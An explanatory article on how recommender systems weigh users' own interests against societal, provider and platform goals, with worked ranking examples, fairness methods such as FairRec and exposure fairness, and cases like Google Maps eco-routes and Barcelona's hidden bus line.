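# When recommender and advice systems pursue societal goals their users never asked for

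## Whose interests a recommender system serves

A recommender system is software that selects and orders options for a person. Web shops, streaming services, hotel sites and job boards use one, and navigation apps and chat assistants do the same when they suggest a road or a restaurant. For example, a driver in Atlanta might ask Google Maps for the way to work and get a route around the edge of the city instead of the central highway. Both routes take about as long, but the app suggests the outer one because each car that stays off the highway lets the others move faster. Arora and Kreidieh reported in *The power of collaboration* (2026) that Google has tried this in ten American cities.

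The driver wanted to get to work and never asked to help reduce highway traffic. An *unrequested goal* is one that a system pursues although the user neither stated nor chose it. It is a *societal goal* when it is meant to benefit third parties or the public rather than the user or the platform's profit. Whether pursuing such a goal does any good, and what the user gives up for it, depends on how the recommender ranks items.

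### From ratings to a ranked list

The core of a recommender is a function that takes a user and an item and returns a number, the *user utility*, which represents how well the item serves that user's own wishes. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, write it as f: U × I → R, where U is the set of users, I the set of items and R an ordered set of values such as the non-negative numbers. The system computes f for the available items and shows the user the few with the highest values.

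Nobody knows these values in advance, so the system has to estimate them, usually from what other people did. Castells and Jannach use a small table of ratings to show the problem:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | ? | ? |
| User 2 | | 4 | 3 | | 5 |
| User 3 | | 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| User 4 | 4 | | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| User 5 | 3 | | 3 | 2 | |

User 1 has not rated items 4 and 5, and the system must decide which to show first. User 2 gave the same ratings as User 1 to the two items they both rated, and loved item 5. User 5 also agrees with User 1 on every item they both rated, and disliked item 4. User 3 disagrees sharply with User 1 about item 2, so a sensible method gives User 3's ratings little weight. Averaging the remaining ratings predicts a score of 4 for item 5 and 2 for item 4, so item 5 is shown first. This method is called collaborative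 filtering, and the GroupLens system automated it for news items in 1994. The main alternative, content-based filtering, recommends items similar to those the user liked before.

Modern recommender systems use far more elaborate models, and they learn mostly from clicks, plays and purchases because few people rate items. Their predictions of what users will like are therefore rougher than they look. For example, the system records a purchase as a 1 even if the buyer hated the item. When a study reports that pursuing a societal goal reduced users' utility by two percent, the researchers have normally calculated that loss from these predictions, without asking users how they feel.

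### Why the order matters

People seldom read a list to the bottom, and operators have good evidence that an item's position affects whether people choose it. In a set of hotel searches from 2012 and 2013, Expedia showed the hotels in random order in about 30 percent of sessions, so a hotel's position in those sessions was unrelated to its quality. Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, analysed 51,510 of these sessions. Moving a hotel from the middle of an average list to the top raised its chance of a click by 1.82 percentage points, about 40 percent of the average click rate, and its chance of a booking by about 38 percent of the average booking rate. Cheap hotels gained much more from a move up than expensive ones.

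The effect seems to come from attention. Ursu's *The Power of Rankings*, on the same Expedia experiment, found that a hotel's rank affected whether people opened its listing, but not whether they bought once they had opened it. *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb* (2024) reports that randomly shuffling the top results of an ordinary search can reduce bookings by 8 percent, but that the same shuffle made no difference on phones when the listings appeared as pins on a map, which doesn't show them in order.

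Whoever sets the order of the options has a good deal of influence over what people end up with, without removing any option or changing a price. This is as useful to anyone with something to sell as it is to anyone with a societal goal.

### Four groups with a stake

For a long time researchers gave this influence little thought because they evaluated recommenders only by user satisfaction. They used this standard because the first systems suggested newsgroup posts, films and music and had no part in any sale, as Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues point out in *Beyond Personalization* (2019). Dating and job sites were the exception, since a match there is worthless unless both sides want it. Economists, meanwhile, had developed a theory of platforms that serve several sides of a market, often by charging only one side. OpenTable, for example, is free for diners but charges restaurants.

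The computer scientist Robin Burke, with Himan Abdollahpouri and others, combined these lines of work. In *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, Burke (2017) described a multistakeholder recommender as one in which the end user is not the only party whose interests count. He named three parties: the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers who supply the items, and the platform. Later literature dates the term to 2017, but Burke, Abdollahpouri and two colleagues had used it in the title of a 2016 workshop paper.

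The 2019 research agenda, whose authors included eBay and Expedia staff (an updated version is titled *Multistakeholder Recommendation*), defined the idea more precisely. A purely user-oriented system should preserve the order of the user's preferences, so whenever the user rates item i at least as high as item j, it must score i at least as high as j. A multistakeholder system may deliberately break this rule, for example by ranking j above i to give j's maker a fair chance. The scores then only rank the items, and first place no longer means that the user will probably like that item best.

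*Multi-stakeholder Recommendation and its Connection to Multi-sided Fairness* (Abdollahpouri and Burke, 2019) extends the three-party model by adding "side stakeholders", people who neither receive nor provide recommendations but are affected by them. When an app like Uber Eats recommends a restaurant across town, for example, a courier has to cycle there. *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi) uses a still broader set of four groups, which suits this subject best: users, providers, the platform and society.

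Some papers divide the affected groups further. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025), a framework for evaluating recommender systems, distinguishes people upstream of the provider, such as a songwriter who earns royalties from someone else's recording, from people downstream of the user, such as children whose teacher picks their books from a recommended list. It also includes third parties such as the agencies that enforce discrimination law. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) includes the people an item is about, such as a community in the news. But the fourth group, society, has not become standard. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) still covers only consumers, providers and the system.

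Burke holds that a recommender system's design should ultimately maximise its owner's utility. Other people have a stake in the system, but their interests count in the design only because the owner has some reason to care about them. Sellers might otherwise leave, the law might demand it, or the organisation might have a social mission.

### Sorting the goals by who gains

Some unrequested goals are for the user's own later benefit. A recipe app might rank lentil soup above the burger that the user's history predicts. This conflict between short-term wishes and long-term well-being arises constantly in health and lifestyle recommenders, and Abdollahpouri and colleagues warn that suggestions too far from the user's taste will persuade nobody, however healthy. The familiar worry about paternalism arises unless the user has switched on a "healthy" setting, in which case they requested the goal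 and there is little to dispute.

Other goals favour providers. Burke gives the example of Etsy, a craft marketplace, which may want new sellers to get a reasonable share of recommendations even though they have had fewer shoppers than established sellers. A ranking that learns from past sales will tend to place new sellers low.

Recommender systems also serve the platform's profit. A hotel site earns a commission that varies by property, so it has a reason to rank the lucrative ones higher. Abdollahpouri and colleagues simulated this kind of ranking with a well-known set of film ratings. They gave each film an invented profit, averaging about $2, and moved profitable films up the list as long as their predicted rating stayed above 4.5 out of 5. Profit per user rose by more than half and accuracy fell only slightly, but this run assumed that users always take something from the list. In a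 second run, users became less likely to buy as relevance fell, and lowering the threshold below about 4.5 lost more in sales than it brought in. Users' tastes therefore limit how far a platform can profitably favor lucrative items, but still leave it considerable room to do so.

Finally, a goal may serve outsiders, such as other drivers on the highway, the residents of a crowded city, or, in an example from Milano and colleagues, a wildlife reserve along an often-recommended route.

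One change to a ranking can belong to several of these categories. In Spotify's Discovery Mode, for example, artists select songs, which are then heard more in personalised contexts such as radio, autoplay and the daily mixes. Spotify charges a commission on streams of those songs in these contexts, according to its *Discovery Mode contexts*. The programme may help a little-known band find an audience and a listener find a new band, and Spotify keeps more of the money.

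This could be a service to artists or a way to cut royalties. Some evidence supports the friendlier reading, at least for listeners. A study of Spotify users, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The art and science of recommender systems*, found that recommenders can steer people towards less popular music and widen their listening without lowering engagement. In the economic model in *"Dance to my Tune!" Discovery Mode and Built-In Recommendation Bias* (2025), however, the platform promotes whatever content is cheapest, to the detriment of what listeners hear, though a model can only show what the platform has an incentive to do. "Helping new artists get discovered" would be an accurate description in either case, so a ranking's stated purpose should not be assumed to be its only one. Burke and colleagues note that Spotify admits, at the bottom of a page about its recommendations,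 that commercial considerations may influence them, and that even this much openness is rare in the industry.

A goal that serves the platform can also benefit its users. In Greminger's simulations of the Expedia data, a ranking designed to maximise revenue also left travellers better off than Expedia's existing order did, because people book more when good hotels are easy to find. Earlier work on the same data, with a different model of how people search, had found a substantial conflict between revenue and consumer welfare. Whether two goals coincide therefore has to be established case by case, and the informative cases are those where they conflict. One test would be whether Etsy kept promoting newcomers in a year when doing so reduced its sales.

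### The tourist and the neighbour

The case for societal goals rests mostly on the economic idea of an *externality*, a cost or benefit that a choice imposes on people who did not make it. Suppose a tourist books a flat in the old centre of Barcelona because it came first in the list. The tourist, the host and the booking site all agreed to the deal and expect to gain from it, but a neighbour who had no say hears suitcases on the stairs at midnight and, as more owners let to visitors, pays a higher rent. *Towards Individual and Multistakeholder Fairness in Tourism Recommender Systems* (2023) lists rising housing costs, pollution and traffic as harms to residents. *Modeling Sustainable City Trips* (2024) names Barcelona, Venice, Rome and Dubrovnik as places with overtourism, meaning visitor numbers high enough to harm the residents, the place or the visit itself.

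One booking does the neighbour little damage, but a recommender gives similar advice to many people and learns from the result. Popular places collect more clicks, which raise their predicted scores and so bring more visitors. Müllner, Schreuer and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multistakeholder Fairness in Tourism* that algorithms often direct streams of tourists unintentionally, in ways that hurt local communities and the environment. A ranking with no societal goal still has societal effects, so leaving outsiders out of the score is hardly neutral.

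The standard method leaves out the neighbour because its ratings table has a row for every user and a column for every item, and she is neither. However well the system learns the tourist's taste, the neighbour's sleep and rent will not affect the score until somebody adds them.

The tourist might not object. Milano and colleagues describe shoppers who, one purchase at a time, pick the cheapest product and ignore the packaging and shipping distance, although as members of society they might well prefer less waste. Clicks record only the preference for the cheapest product, so past behaviour can't show whether users would endorse or resent a goal they never asked for.

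Müllner and colleagues compared 24 publications from tourism management with 20 from computer science. They found that tourism researchers try to learn what residents and businesses need by involving them, while computer scientists rely on a few mathematical fairness criteria. A formula can balance the tourist's interests against the neighbour's only after someone has decided how much weight each gets. Evaluating a system that steers people for the sake of others therefore means asking what the user gives up, what somebody else gets in return, and who had the authority to make that trade.

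## How a societal goal enters a ranking

To bring the neighbour into the ranking, a designer can give each option a second number beside its user utility u. This number, the *societal value* v, represents how much good the option does for people other than the user. For a tourist attraction it might be 1 if the place has room for more visitors and 0 if it is overcrowded. The system then ranks the options by a weighted sum:

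score = (1 − λ)·u + λ·v

The trade-off weight λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the system ranks items only by the user's predicted taste, and at 1 that taste has no effect on the ranking.

Some large platforms already rank by weighted sums, so they could add a societal goal as one more term, with little other change to the system. According to PPC Land's article *X's algorithm source code drops*, the code that X (formerly Twitter) published in January 2026 predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it, share it or block its author. It then multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for reactions such as blocking, and adds up the results.

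### The price of an uncrowded place

Suppose a travel app has two slots to fill and four attractions to choose from:

| Attraction | User utility u | Societal value v |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 | 1 |

With λ at 0, the app lists A and B. C replaces B once (1 − λ)·0.7 + λ exceeds (1 − λ)·0.8, which happens when λ/(1 − λ) exceeds 0.1, meaning λ is above about 0.091. D replaces A when λ/(1 − λ) exceeds 0.5, meaning λ is above about 0.333.

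| λ | List | Total user utility | Uncrowded places |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.091 | A and B | 1.7 | 0 |
| 0.091 to 0.333 | A and C | 1.6 | 1 |
| above 0.333 | C and D | 1.1 | 2 |

The first uncrowded place lowers the tourist's utility by 0.1 and the second by a further 0.5, and each enters the list when λ/(1 − λ) reaches that loss. λ therefore sets how much the tourist gives up for other people's benefit. An operator who sets λ to 0.2 has decided that one uncrowded recommendation is worth a loss of up to 0.25 in the tourist's utility, whether or not anyone at the company thinks of it that way. This tradeoff also depends on the units. If the operator gave uncrowded places a value of 10 instead of 1, a λ of only 0.05 would fill the list with C and D.

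A small weight on the societal goal can leave users almost as well off. When two options suit the user about equally well, a slight preference for the less crowded one decides which ranks higher, and here the tourist gives up only 6 percent. *Sustainability Driven Recommender Systems* (Merinov, Massimo and Ricci, 2022) reports a similar result from a simulation of visitors to an Italian village with 20 attractions. The simulation ranked attractions by u + α·v, which is the same formula with α = λ/(1 − λ), and v fell as a place filled up, reaching zero at ten visitors and then turning negative. With α at 0.2, the environmental score improved greatly and the visitors' utility fell only slightly. Recalculating v for each new arrival matters, because an app that sends everybody to C will soon make C crowded.

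The tourist's loss can also jump. While λ is between 0.091 and 0.333, the only loss comes from C moving above A. Just past 0.333, the tourist loses 0.5 at once. A team that raises the weight gradually and gets no complaints could easily conclude, wrongly, that the next step is safe too.

For much the same reason, a published weight reveals little about its effect. Twitter released its engagement formula in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that outsiders still couldn't work out how much extra reach paying subscribers got from their boosted scores, because the effect depended on the user and the tweet.

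### Guaranteeing a minimum

Instead of setting a price, the operator can set a target. The app then picks the list that is best for the user among those that do enough for others:

maximise Σu, subject to Σv ≥ m

With m = 1 this gives A and C, and with m = 2 it gives C and D. The weighted sum produced the same lists, but the two methods treat people with other tastes differently. Suppose a second tourist cares only for famous sights and has utilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 for the four places. At λ = 0.2 this tourist still gets A and B, because replacing B with C would lower the tourist's utility by 0.5 and the operator accepts a loss of at most 0.25. A minimum of one uncrowded place would put C on the list despite that loss. A weight therefore limits how much utility the user can lose on each recommendation, while a minimum guarantees residents a set number of uncrowded places on the list,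 however much utility the user loses.

A constraint can protect the user instead. According to Google's help page, Google Maps recommends the most fuel-efficient route when its arrival time is roughly the same as the fastest route's, which limits how much time the driver can lose. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a survey with co-authors from Meta, Google and Spotify, describes a related practice in industry. After a team has improved, say, the political diversity of a news feed, it often sets "guardrails" that limit how far later changes may reduce that diversity.

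How much a minimum costs depends on how strict it is and on how much people's tastes differ. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, measured this with a prototype that recommends research preprints to authors. They divided each reader's utility by the most that reader could get (U), and each paper's utility by what it would get if the system showed it to everybody (I). They then solved this problem:

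maximise min U, subject to min I ≥ γ·I*

Here min U is the value for the worst-off reader, min I is the value for the worst-off paper, and I* is the highest value min I can reach. In samples of 200 papers and 500 authors, the worst-off reader lost fairly little until γ reached about 0.9, after which the loss rose steeply. Groups of readers with similar interests lost more. When tastes differ, most papers appeal to somebody, so guaranteeing each paper some attention takes little from readers.

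### Rearranging a finished list

An operator can also leave the recommender alone and rearrange its output. *PreferRec* (2026) defines this *re-ranking* as follows: a base recommender produces N candidates for a user, and a second step builds the final list of K items from them. The second step can use a weight or a minimum, and it can also judge the list as a whole:

choose the K items S that maximise (1 − λ)·Σu + λ·V(S)

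V(S) is the societal value of the whole list. If the residents only need each tourist to see one quiet alternative, V could be 1 for any list with at least one uncrowded place. The app would then have no reason to replace A and C with C and D. But scoring every possible list would take too much computing, since there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to fill ten ordered slots from 100 candidates, so systems have to approximate.

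A re-ranker also can't show what the first step left out. If the base recommender passes on only A, B and C, the tourist will never see D, however high the weight. A first step that favours popular places can therefore defeat the goal. Burke and colleagues describe building the other stakeholders' interests into the recommendation algorithm itself instead, which avoids this problem but means changing the core of the system.

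### Which compromise to pick

The four attractions make six possible pairs:

| Pair | User utility | Uncrowded places |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.7 | 0 |
| A and C | 1.6 | 1 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 1 |
| A and D | 1.3 | 1 |
| B and D | 1.2 | 1 |
| C and D | 1.1 | 2 |

Nobody has a reason to choose B and C, because A and C give the tourist more and do just as much for the residents. The pair A and C *dominates* the pair B and C, meaning that it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. It also dominates A and D, and B and D. The three pairs that no other pair dominates are A and B, A and C, and C and D. They form the *Pareto frontier*.

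The frontier is useful for finding waste. An operator whose app shows B and C can make the tourist better off without making anyone else worse off. But the frontier can't rank the three remaining pairs, because switching from any one of them to another makes either the tourist or the residents worse off. *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) calls dominance "preference-free" for this reason, and uses a stated preference, such as a set of weights, to select one point.

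Researchers have proposed rules for choosing the trade-off, but these rules also require a choice. One, described in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026), picks the point nearest to the "utopia point", where every measure is at its best. In the example, that point has a utility of 1.7 and two uncrowded places. C and D are closest to it, at a distance of 0.6, against about 1.0 for A and C. If the operator first rescales both measures to run from 0 to 1, A and C are closest, at 0.53 against 1, so the result depends on the choice of scale instead of λ. *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier* (2025) makes the choice explicit by letting the evaluator set the reference point with a number α, where 0.5 means the midpoint of the frontier. Burke and colleagues also mention asking experts to compare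 pairs of results and training a model on their answers, which leaves the judgement to the experts.

The frontier also shows that a weight and a minimum aren't always interchangeable. Suppose the app has one slot and can show A, D or E, where E has a utility of 0.6 and a societal value of 0.5. Neither A nor D dominates E, yet no weight will select it, because λ/(1 − λ) would have to be above 0.6 for E to beat A and below 0.4 for E to beat D. A minimum societal value of 0.5 does select E. Greenwood and colleagues describe the two approaches as conceptually "dual", but their model allows the system to randomise, which removes this difference. Showing A to half the tourists and D to the other half gives the same average societal value as E and a higher average utility, 0.65.

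### What the user can see and escape

A weight, a minimum and a re-ranker all look the same to the user, who sees only a list. Other levers change how the options are presented. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020) lists 87 ways to nudge people, that is, to influence a choice through its presentation without taking options away. The levers below are ordered from the easiest to notice and escape to the hardest.

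| Lever | What the user can see | How the user can undo or escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The mark, and its meaning if the app explains it | Ignore it |
| Persuasive wording | The message, but not why the operator chose it | Ignore it, perhaps with some guilt |
| Default | The preselected option, often without the reason | Pick another option or change the setting |
| Weight, minimum or re-ranking | The finished list, but not the order it replaced | Scroll on, search by name or re-sort, if the app allows it |
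| Removal | Nothing | Hear of the option somewhere else |

An operator can rank items by the user's taste and use labels to promote another goal. Jesse and Jannach imagine a recipe app that ranks dishes by how well they suit the user and highlights the healthier ones. Google Maps uses a green leaf as such a label.

Users can also see persuasive wording, but its purpose can be harder to judge. "Most visitors today are choosing the quiet side of town" appeals to the wish to follow others, and "help keep the old town liveable" appeals to conscience. Both messages might be true. Stray and colleagues note that an explanation can aim to show how a system works or to change what people do, and these aims can conflict. For example, a tourist who reads that C is "a great match for you" learns nothing about the residents.

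Defaults matter because most people don't change them. When Google announced its greener routes in 2021, it planned to make the eco-friendly route the default wherever that route took about as long as the alternatives, according to a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. If drivers turn this setting off, Google Maps stops considering fuel when it recommends a route, although a leaf icon still marks the most efficient alternative. The setting helps only drivers who find it, and Stray and colleagues report that most people don't use a recommender's controls and many don't know they exist. In one experiment they cite, people were more satisfied with a system that had controls, even though the controls had random effects.

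A user can't ask for a neutral ranking, since any list has to put something first. But the app could offer the order it would have used at λ = 0, without the societal goal. A button for that order would let users opt out of the goal and see what it had changed.

Removing an option from the results leaves no trace in them. Tourists filled the 116, a small neighbourhood bus near Barcelona's Park Güell, and residents struggled to board. The city council arranged for Google Maps and other navigation apps to drop the line. Daily ridership fell from more than 3,000 to under 2,000, and on some days to under 1,000, according to Catalan News' *Barcelona tackles tourist disturbances in Parc Güell affecting locals* (2024). Euronews (2024) reported that Albert Batlle, a deputy mayor, would neither confirm nor deny that the council was behind the removal, although Google said that bus routes disappear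 only at the council's request. The council later listed the removal in an official plan, *Mesura de govern per a la millora de la mobilitat*.

Tourists could still board the bus if they read the sign at the stop, but they would not learn about it from the app. The line disappeared from residents' apps too. Councillor Laia Bonet said that this "shouldn't happen" and called the measure exceptional. Jesse and Jannach point out that filtering out options conflicts with a common definition of digital nudging, which requires that people remain free to choose.

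### When the numbers are wrong

All the formulas treat u and v as known, but both are estimates. Suppose the system predicts that the tourist would get 0.7 from C, but the tourist would really get only 0.4. At λ = 0.1 the app replaces B with C and records a loss of 0.1, but the tourist has lost 0.4.

Newcomers are especially exposed to this kind of error because a system without data on a person may assume they share the average of everyone else's tastes. If half the users love an item and half hate it, the system will assume a newcomer is mildly indifferent. A system that must show unpopular items to someone will therefore tend to choose newcomers, who seem to mind least. Greenwood and colleagues proved that in a model with two groups of opposite tastes, users whose tastes are wrongly estimated can lose nearly all their utility under a strict minimum for items, but at most half without it.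 In the preprint data, the minimum did not make the error more harmful on average, because readers whom the system treated as newcomers already got very poor recommendations.

Averages can hide such losses. If the mean loss is 0.1, every tourist might lose 0.1, or one in five might lose 0.5 while the rest lose nothing, so Burke and colleagues suggest checking subgroups and individuals as well.

If the societal value is wrong, the user may get a worse result without any benefit to society. Google Maps assumes a petrol engine unless the driver enters another type, but hybrids and electric cars do comparatively well in stop-and-go traffic, according to its help page. An electric car driver who hasn't entered the engine type may therefore get a slightly slower route that also uses more energy. People may also change their behaviour once they know what the system rewards, an effect known as Goodhart's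 law. The owner of an attraction, for instance, might overstate its capacity so that it never counts as crowded.

### What old clicks cannot show

Before releasing a new ranking, a team usually tests it *offline*, on records of what users did in the past. This test can show which lists a given λ would produce, but not how people would respond to them, because the records contain only responses to the lists the old system showed. If the app always listed A and B, nobody could click on C, so the missing clicks don't mean that people dislike it. *Dear Algo* (2026) makes this point about recommender benchmarks in general.

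Statisticians can partly solve the problem if the old system sometimes showed C at random. If C had a one in fifty chance of appearing, each click on it counts fifty times. This method, called inverse propensity scoring, works only if the operator recorded the probabilities and every relevant option had some chance of appearing. Expedia's shuffled hotel lists meet these conditions, but many commercial systems don't. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond IPS* that in large advertising systems, auctions, filters and business rules alter the ranking before anyone sees it, and the probabilities are often unavailable.

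Malmir and colleagues at Meta instead train a model to predict clicks and then replay the new ranking on old sessions. They split the possible error into three parts: error from the limited number of test sessions, mistakes about items the old system showed often, and mistakes about items it showed rarely or never. Under favourable conditions, more data shrinks the first two towards zero, but the third remains however many old clicks the team collects. They therefore estimate how much of the new ranking consists of items the old system rarely or never showed. If the share is too large, the ranking should go to a live A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one.

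A ranking with a societal goal is likely to include a large share of items that the old ranking passed over, because its purpose is to show them to people. The replay method also assumes that a person would respond to a given item in the same way under either ranking. This assumption is doubtful here, since a tourist disappointed by two tips may ignore the third. Merinov and colleagues acknowledge that visitors might not follow the routes their system suggests, which would undo the gains in their simulation.

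Live tests are still necessary when simulated users are available. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) uses language models to judge which of two lists a person would prefer, but only to choose which candidates to test live. A live test can also be too short. Stray and colleagues say users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a changed recommender. A two-week trial in July can show whether tourists went to C, but not whether they still trusted the app in December or whether C had become crowded by then.

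## Sharing attention fairly among providers

Rankings distribute users' attention among providers, the people and firms whose items the system recommends. Providers depend on this attention because users can't book a flat or hire a candidate they never see, and it is limited because each list has only one first place. A provider fairness rule divides the attention, or the income it brings, among providers. Weights and minimums can implement such a rule, but someone must first define a fair share.

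### Why attention concentrates

Ranking by predicted taste tends to share attention very unevenly. *FairRec* (Patro, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) simulated giving each user a list of 20 businesses, chosen from 855 in and around Manhattan, using ratings from Google's local listings. With a standard prediction method, the less visible half of the businesses got 5 percent of all exposure. Among artists on the music site Last.fm, the less visible half got 11 percent. Ranking the businesses by a cruder score, average rating divided by distance from the user, gave the less visible half 32 percent, probably because different people have different businesses nearby.

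Part of the cause is *position bias*, which means that people mostly choose from the top of a list, as the hotel experiments showed. Another part is *popularity bias*, which means that prediction models tend to favour items that are already popular. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examined a music model on a set of Spotify playlists. Songs that were common in the training data took an even larger share of the recommendations, and many rare songs got none. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one party gets nearly everything, was 0.87.

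Feedback from past clicks then widens the gap, as it does between popular and lesser-known tourist destinations. Short-video platforms can deliberately build in this loop. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) simulates a platform where a new video that holds its first viewers' attention moves on to a stage of about 500 showings, while a weaker one gets little more traffic. Quality may suffer too. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) presents an economic model in which newcomers who expect little early exposure put in less effort. The platform then rates newcomers as low quality and tries out even fewer of them.

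### What a place in the list is worth

Researchers usually estimate an item's *exposure*, the attention it can expect from its position, with a formula borrowed from the evaluation of search engines:

exposure = 1 / log₂(rank + 1)

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) ranks six applicants for a software job in its example. Exposure falls with rank, from 1 in first place to 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. A relevance of 0.77 means 77 percent of the employers who run this search would find the applicant relevant.

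| Rank | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure | Share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 | 19% |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 | 15% |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 | 13% |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 | 12% |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 | 11% |

The top two applicants are almost equally relevant, yet the first gets nearly 60 percent more exposure than the second. The three women together get 1.17, against 2.13 for the men. That is 45 percent less, for an average difference in relevance of 0.03. (Singh and Joachims put the gap at 30 percent, but their formula gives 45.)

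The formula is a convention that researchers still use, for example in *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026). But an item that stands out visually draws more attention than its position predicts, according to work cited in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022). It also matters who sees the item. Burke and colleagues point out that a streaming service could give an emerging musician plenty of exposure by recommending their songs only to existing fans, which would do little to build an audience.

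### Exposure in proportion to merit

Singh and Joachims's best-known rule is that exposure should be proportional to relevance, which serves here as the measure of merit. For the two groups of applicants, the ratio of average exposures would have to be 0.79 to 0.76. The women's share of exposure would rise from 36 to 49 percent.

No single list can do this, because somebody has to come first. The system therefore varies the order from one employer to the next. It looks for a table of probabilities P, in which P_ij is the chance that applicant i appears at rank j, and solves this problem:

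maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ u_i · P_ij · v_j, subject to the fairness rule

Here u_i is the applicant's relevance and v_j is the exposure at rank j. Each row and each column of P must add up to 1, so that every applicant gets one place and every place gets one applicant. A standard method splits P into a mixture of ordinary rankings, and the system draws one for each employer. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that the list doesn't reshuffle whenever someone repeats a search.

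With only the top two applicants, the rule would put the better one first in about 51 percent of searches instead of all of them. Employers' total utility, measured as the sum of each applicant's relevance times exposure, would fall by about 0.1 percent.

Proportional exposure is still harsh on weaker candidates. An applicant half as relevant as another gets half the exposure, and employers who see that applicant are half as likely to click, so the applicant gets a quarter of the clicks. Singh and Joachims also offer a version that makes clicks, rather than exposure, proportional to merit. If each individual counted as a separate group, this version would give everyone equal exposure, so it only makes sense for larger groups.

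### A guaranteed minimum

FairRec guarantees every provider a minimum amount of attention, regardless of merit. Patro and colleagues compare this to a minimum wage, which keeps anyone from earning almost nothing but does not make incomes equal. They also want to spread the resulting loss fairly among users.

Suppose a site shows two flats to each of three travellers and has four hosts, P, Q, R and S. The algorithm works as follows:

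1. It divides the number of slots by the number of hosts and rounds down. Six slots and four hosts give a floor of one showing each.
2. It makes that many copies of each host and deals them out in turns. On each turn, a traveller gets the remaining host they like best, but never the same host twice. Ana gets P, Ben gets Q and Cleo gets R. Then it is Ana's turn again, and only S is left.
3. Once the copies run out, it fills the remaining slots by taste alone, starting with the next traveller in line. Ben and Cleo both get P.

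| | P | Q | R | S | Usual list | FairRec list | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | P, Q | P, S | 71% |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | P, Q | Q, P | 100% |
| Cleo | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | P, Q | R, P | 93% |

R and S, which nobody would have seen, now get one showing each. Taking turns stops one traveller from getting all the unpopular hosts, and it guarantees *envy-freeness up to one item*. Ana would rather have Ben's list, which is worth 1.7 to her, than her own, which is worth 1.2. But if P were removed from Ben's list, the rest would be worth only 0.8 to her, less than her own list, so the guarantee holds.

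This guarantee is weaker than "the loss is spread evenly" suggests, since Ana loses 29 percent and Ben loses nothing. One item matters less on a list of twenty. In experiments with longer lists, users' losses varied less under FairRec than under random recommendations or a rule that always showed the least-seen providers. That last rule gave providers almost equal exposure but caused large losses for users.

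Every provider gets at least one showing, and all but at most k of them reach the full floor, where k is the length of each list. A few may fall short because the last users in line may already have those providers on their lists. The floor is lower when more providers share the slots. In the Google data, with 11,172 users and 20 slots each, it is 261 showings per business. Last.fm had 1,892 users and 17,632 artists, so the floor there is two showings per artist, too few to earn anyone a living.

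A platform can also set the floor lower. As Patro and colleagues raised it towards the maximum, exposure became more equal, but users' average utility fell and popular providers lost more. The drop in exposure, averaged over all providers, reached 20 percent. *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (Biswas, Patro and colleagues, 2022) extended the method with FairRecPlus, which recovers some of the users' utility by swapping items among users who envy one another's lists. FairRecPlus keeps the same guarantees but takes more computing time.

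### Representation at LinkedIn

A platform can also set shares of attention for groups. LinkedIn sells recruiters a search tool that ranks its members as candidates for a job. In the 2010s, the tool's model based this ranking on the predicted chance of a successful hire. According to MIT Technology Review (2021), men are more likely than women to list skills in which they are less proficient, and they often approach recruiters more aggressively. A model that learns from such behaviour can favour men for reasons that have little to do with how well they would do the job.

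*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn changed its recruiter search so that the top results would mirror the gender mix of everyone who met the search criteria. LinkedIn's customers had shown a keen interest in finding diverse talent, so this goal was partly requested, though not by each recruiter for each search. If p is a group's share of the candidates who meet the criteria, the group should have between p·k (rounded down) and p·k (rounded up) of the first k places, for every k.

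A re-ranker fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the re-ranker takes that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group that hasn't reached its maximum. Suppose 40 percent of the qualified candidates are women, but men have the highest scores. The first five places then go to a man, a man, a woman, a man and a woman. Women get 40 percent of the places but only 30 percent of the exposure, as calculated by the logarithmic formula.

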